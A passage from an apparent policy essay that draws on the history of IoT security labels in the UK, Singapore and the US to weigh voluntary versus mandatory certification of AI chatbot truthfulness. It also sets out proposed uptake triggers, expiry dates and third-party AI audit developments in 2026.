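The UK published a voluntary code of practice for manufacturers in 2018. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill* explains that the government initially wanted the industry to regulate itself, but became concerned about how few companies were following the code. In its 2019 *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things*, the government planned to run a voluntary security label until a law came into force. It later concluded in its *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet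 of Things* that a voluntary approach wasn't enough, because some manufacturers would not take responsibility for security.

A UK government impact assessment (October 2021) compared a voluntary label, a compulsory label showing whether a device met a minimum standard, and a law requiring every device to meet that standard. The government preferred the law, starting with the top three of the code's 13 guidelines. Parliament passed it in December 2022, and it took effect on April 29, 2024, according to the UK government's *Secure by design*. Turning a few well-understood rules into an enforceable minimum took more than five years.

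Singapore launched a four-level cyber-security label in October 2020. The Straits Times' *3 Singapore smart home hub, Wi-Fi router brands carry new cyber-security label* (2020) reported that by December four products from three brands had the label, all at Level 1, which required unique default passwords and automatic software updates. These products cost about the same as unlabelled ones, so there was little sign that buyers were paying extra for the label.

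Singapore then made Level 1 compulsory for home routers. The Atlantic Council (2022) counted 176 labels by July 2022, triple the number at the start of that year, but 148 of them (84%) were at Level 1 and many were for routers. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how many manufacturers would have volunteered. The concentration at Level 1 also resembles the US refrigerator market, where many models only just qualified.

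By mid-February 2026, 870 products had received a cybersecurity label, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026), a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). Residential routers must meet Level 2 by 2027. The Online Citizen's *Singapore to mandate higher cybersecurity standards for residential routers by 2027* (2026) links the higher requirement to a 2025 incident in which attackers infected more than 2,700 devices, including routers and baby monitors.

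The US label, the Cyber Trust Mark, is still not on any products. The Biden administration announced it in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the framework in March 2024, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*. The FCC had conditionally approved 11 organisations to administer the label and made one of them, UL Solutions, the lead administrator (FCC, 2026). But the agency paused the programme in June 2025 over UL Solutions' links with China, and the company withdrew on December 19, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026).

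The FCC chose a replacement, the ioXt Alliance, in April 2026 and hopes to see labelled products in 2027, but the security requirements and test methods are still unfinished. In October the FCC asked for comments on how to run the label, including on a proposal that manufacturers renew their certification every three years. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) adds that baby monitors, home security cameras and children's products might face more frequent checks after they go on sale.

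We can't tell from the US figure of zero whether manufacturers want the label, because they have had no chance to apply. In the UK, manufacturers could have followed the code at any time, so weak uptake was a much better reason to legislate.

Truthfulness would also be harder to certify than what these schemes checked. Two inspectors should agree on whether a router has a unique default password, but a measured rate of negligent falsehoods depends on which questions the examiner asks. AI also changes faster. If Model E halved its rate every year, the rate would fall from 16 to 0.5 in the five years the UK took to legislate, and a limit of 4 would no longer exclude the model.

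### Outside audits of AI companies in 2026

AI companies also began to move from voluntary promises towards outside checks in 2026, but for safety rather than truthfulness. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 under a September accord with the White House. The accord's other goals include control standards and board reviews, both with January dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a source that describes the accord as nonbinding, so a company that misses the deadline would break a public promise but not a law.

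Illinois has gone further with a new law that DLA Piper (2026) described in July 2026 as the only AI law in the US that requires third-party audits. The law sets rules on auditors' independence, experience and access to the materials they need. The law firm Morrison Foerster says annual audits of large developers start in 2028. Members of Congress have also proposed federal systems of independent verifiers. In July, Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes such verifiers, welcomed one of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act.

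Other states have chosen looser arrangements. California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September, creates a framework for independent verifiers, and another measure sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot, Fathom reports, and Virginia ordered a study.

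Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan that would give companies some protection from liability if they volunteered for certification and met a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety. The FCC refused to offer similar protection with the Cyber Trust Mark, so manufacturers will have to weigh the mark's commercial value against the risk of being sued over what it implies.

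Protection from liability would be an odd reward for truthfulness because it would be worth most to the developers of the least accurate models that pass. In the earlier example, where one harmed user in a hundred sued and won, complete protection would save Model A's developer 0.05 per sale and Model C's developer 0.20. It would be safer to let a court treat the certificate as one piece of evidence of reasonable care, if it applied only to the certified version and the subjects tested.

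None of these measures requires anyone to count false claims. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its safety plan even if its chatbot had Model E's error rate. But the measures could help a truthfulness scheme by creating a supply of auditors and rules on their independence. AI safety claims now rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). If truthfulness claims were tested the same way, a developer could choose the certifier with the easiest questions.

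### Triggers and expiry dates

A government that starts with a voluntary label should state in advance what would make it go further. Otherwise developers could call almost any level of uptake a success, and critics could call it a failure. For example, it might make disclosure compulsory if all three of these results held two years after certifiers began accepting applications:

| What to measure | Result needed |
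|---|---|
| Share of use that goes to certified systems | Below 50% |
| Falsehood rate of uncertified systems | At least twice that of certified ones |
| Pass-or-fail decisions that a second certifier reverses, leaving out models near the limit | Below 5% |

The exact figures are debatable, but how uptake and the deadline are defined matters a great deal. Uptake should measure use, not the number of models. If Models A and B were certified but had only 5% of users between them, 40% of the models would be certified, but 95% of users would be using uncertified ones. Singapore's figure of 870 products isn't an uptake rate either, because it doesn't show how many unlabelled devices people buy. The deadline should run only from the date developers can apply. If the US had set a deadline that ran from the announcement, it would by now have blamed manufacturers for the FCC's delays.

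To measure the gap between certified and uncertified systems, the regulator has to test both. If Models A, B and C were certified, their average rate would be 2.3, compared with 12 for Models D and E. With a gap that wide, low uptake would mean that many people were using much worse models. If the gap were small, low uptake would probably mean that good developers weren't bothering to apply, and a cheaper test might help more than a legal duty.

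The limit on reversed decisions prevents a government from giving a bad test legal force. It excludes models near the certification limit because chance alone will often change their results. Two independent tests of 10,000 claims would disagree about Model C half the time, and hardly ever about the other four. If all five models were counted, about 10% of decisions would change even if the certifiers made no mistakes, so the 5% condition could never be met.

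Developers might certify just enough systems to stay above 50% and avoid the duty. This would be a partial success, since more people would use certified systems. An expected mandate can change behaviour before it arrives, as may have happened with restaurant grades in Los Angeles County.

Disclosure could become compulsory automatically unless legislators voted to stop it, which would make the change harder for lobbyists to delay. Requiring a licence should need a new vote, because licensing gives a captured certifier much more power.

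The rule also needs an expiry date, like the one in the federal memo on truth-seeking AI, so that someone has to justify keeping it. A draft House bill would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A truthfulness rule might last five years, long enough for two rounds of measurement.

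An expiry date gives developers some reason to do the minimum and wait. A government could reduce this problem by replacing the licence with compulsory disclosure when it expires. If buyers had learned by then to distrust systems without a certificate, most developers might keep theirs anyway.

The certificate should expire much sooner than the rule does. Security labels under the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* last three years, and the FCC has proposed the same period. Three years may suit a router but is too long for a language model.

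### Whether to wait for a better test

Supporters of early legislation argue that voluntary schemes delay it, because companies can cite the label as proof that the industry is dealing with the problem and legislators can move on to something else. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* says AI governance must move beyond voluntary frameworks, and Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026) calls for mandatory vetting of the most advanced models before release. Both mainly address dangers much worse than a wrong answer about a tax deadline, so the case for acting before the test is ready is weaker for most falsehoods.

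The UK's experience partly supports them. Manufacturers could keep selling insecure devices for more than five years after the code appeared, and many of those devices will have stayed in homes long afterwards. But the UK based its law on the code and on an international standard, so the voluntary period also gave it rules to enforce. It is hard to say how much sooner the UK could have legislated without those rules.

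The opposing argument is that an early mandate locks in a poor test. Laboratories invest in it, developers train their models to pass it, and both then resist changing it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* objects that the audits and purchasing requirements in a framework proposed by OpenAI depend on methods that don't exist yet. A mandate can also be too narrow to have much effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have done little to change employers' behavior.

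Early mandates can be weakened later, though. Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024 and replaced it before its main duties took effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that the new version drops the required impact assessments and risk-management programmes. A truthfulness mandate with a weak test could be undone in the same way, and legislators might then be reluctant to try again when a better test was ready.

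Singapore reduced both risks by making only the lowest level compulsory, and only for routers, while letting manufacturers volunteer for higher ones. By July 2022, 16 products had reached Level 2, so well before the government decided to require that level, it knew manufacturers could meet it.

Similarly, a medical chatbot law could begin by requiring every provider to publish a score, then exclude only models that exceed a loose limit, such as 11 falsehoods per 1,000 claims. Meanwhile, developers could volunteer for a stricter limit of 4. If several volunteered and certifiers usually agreed about which models passed, legislators could make the stricter limit compulsory.
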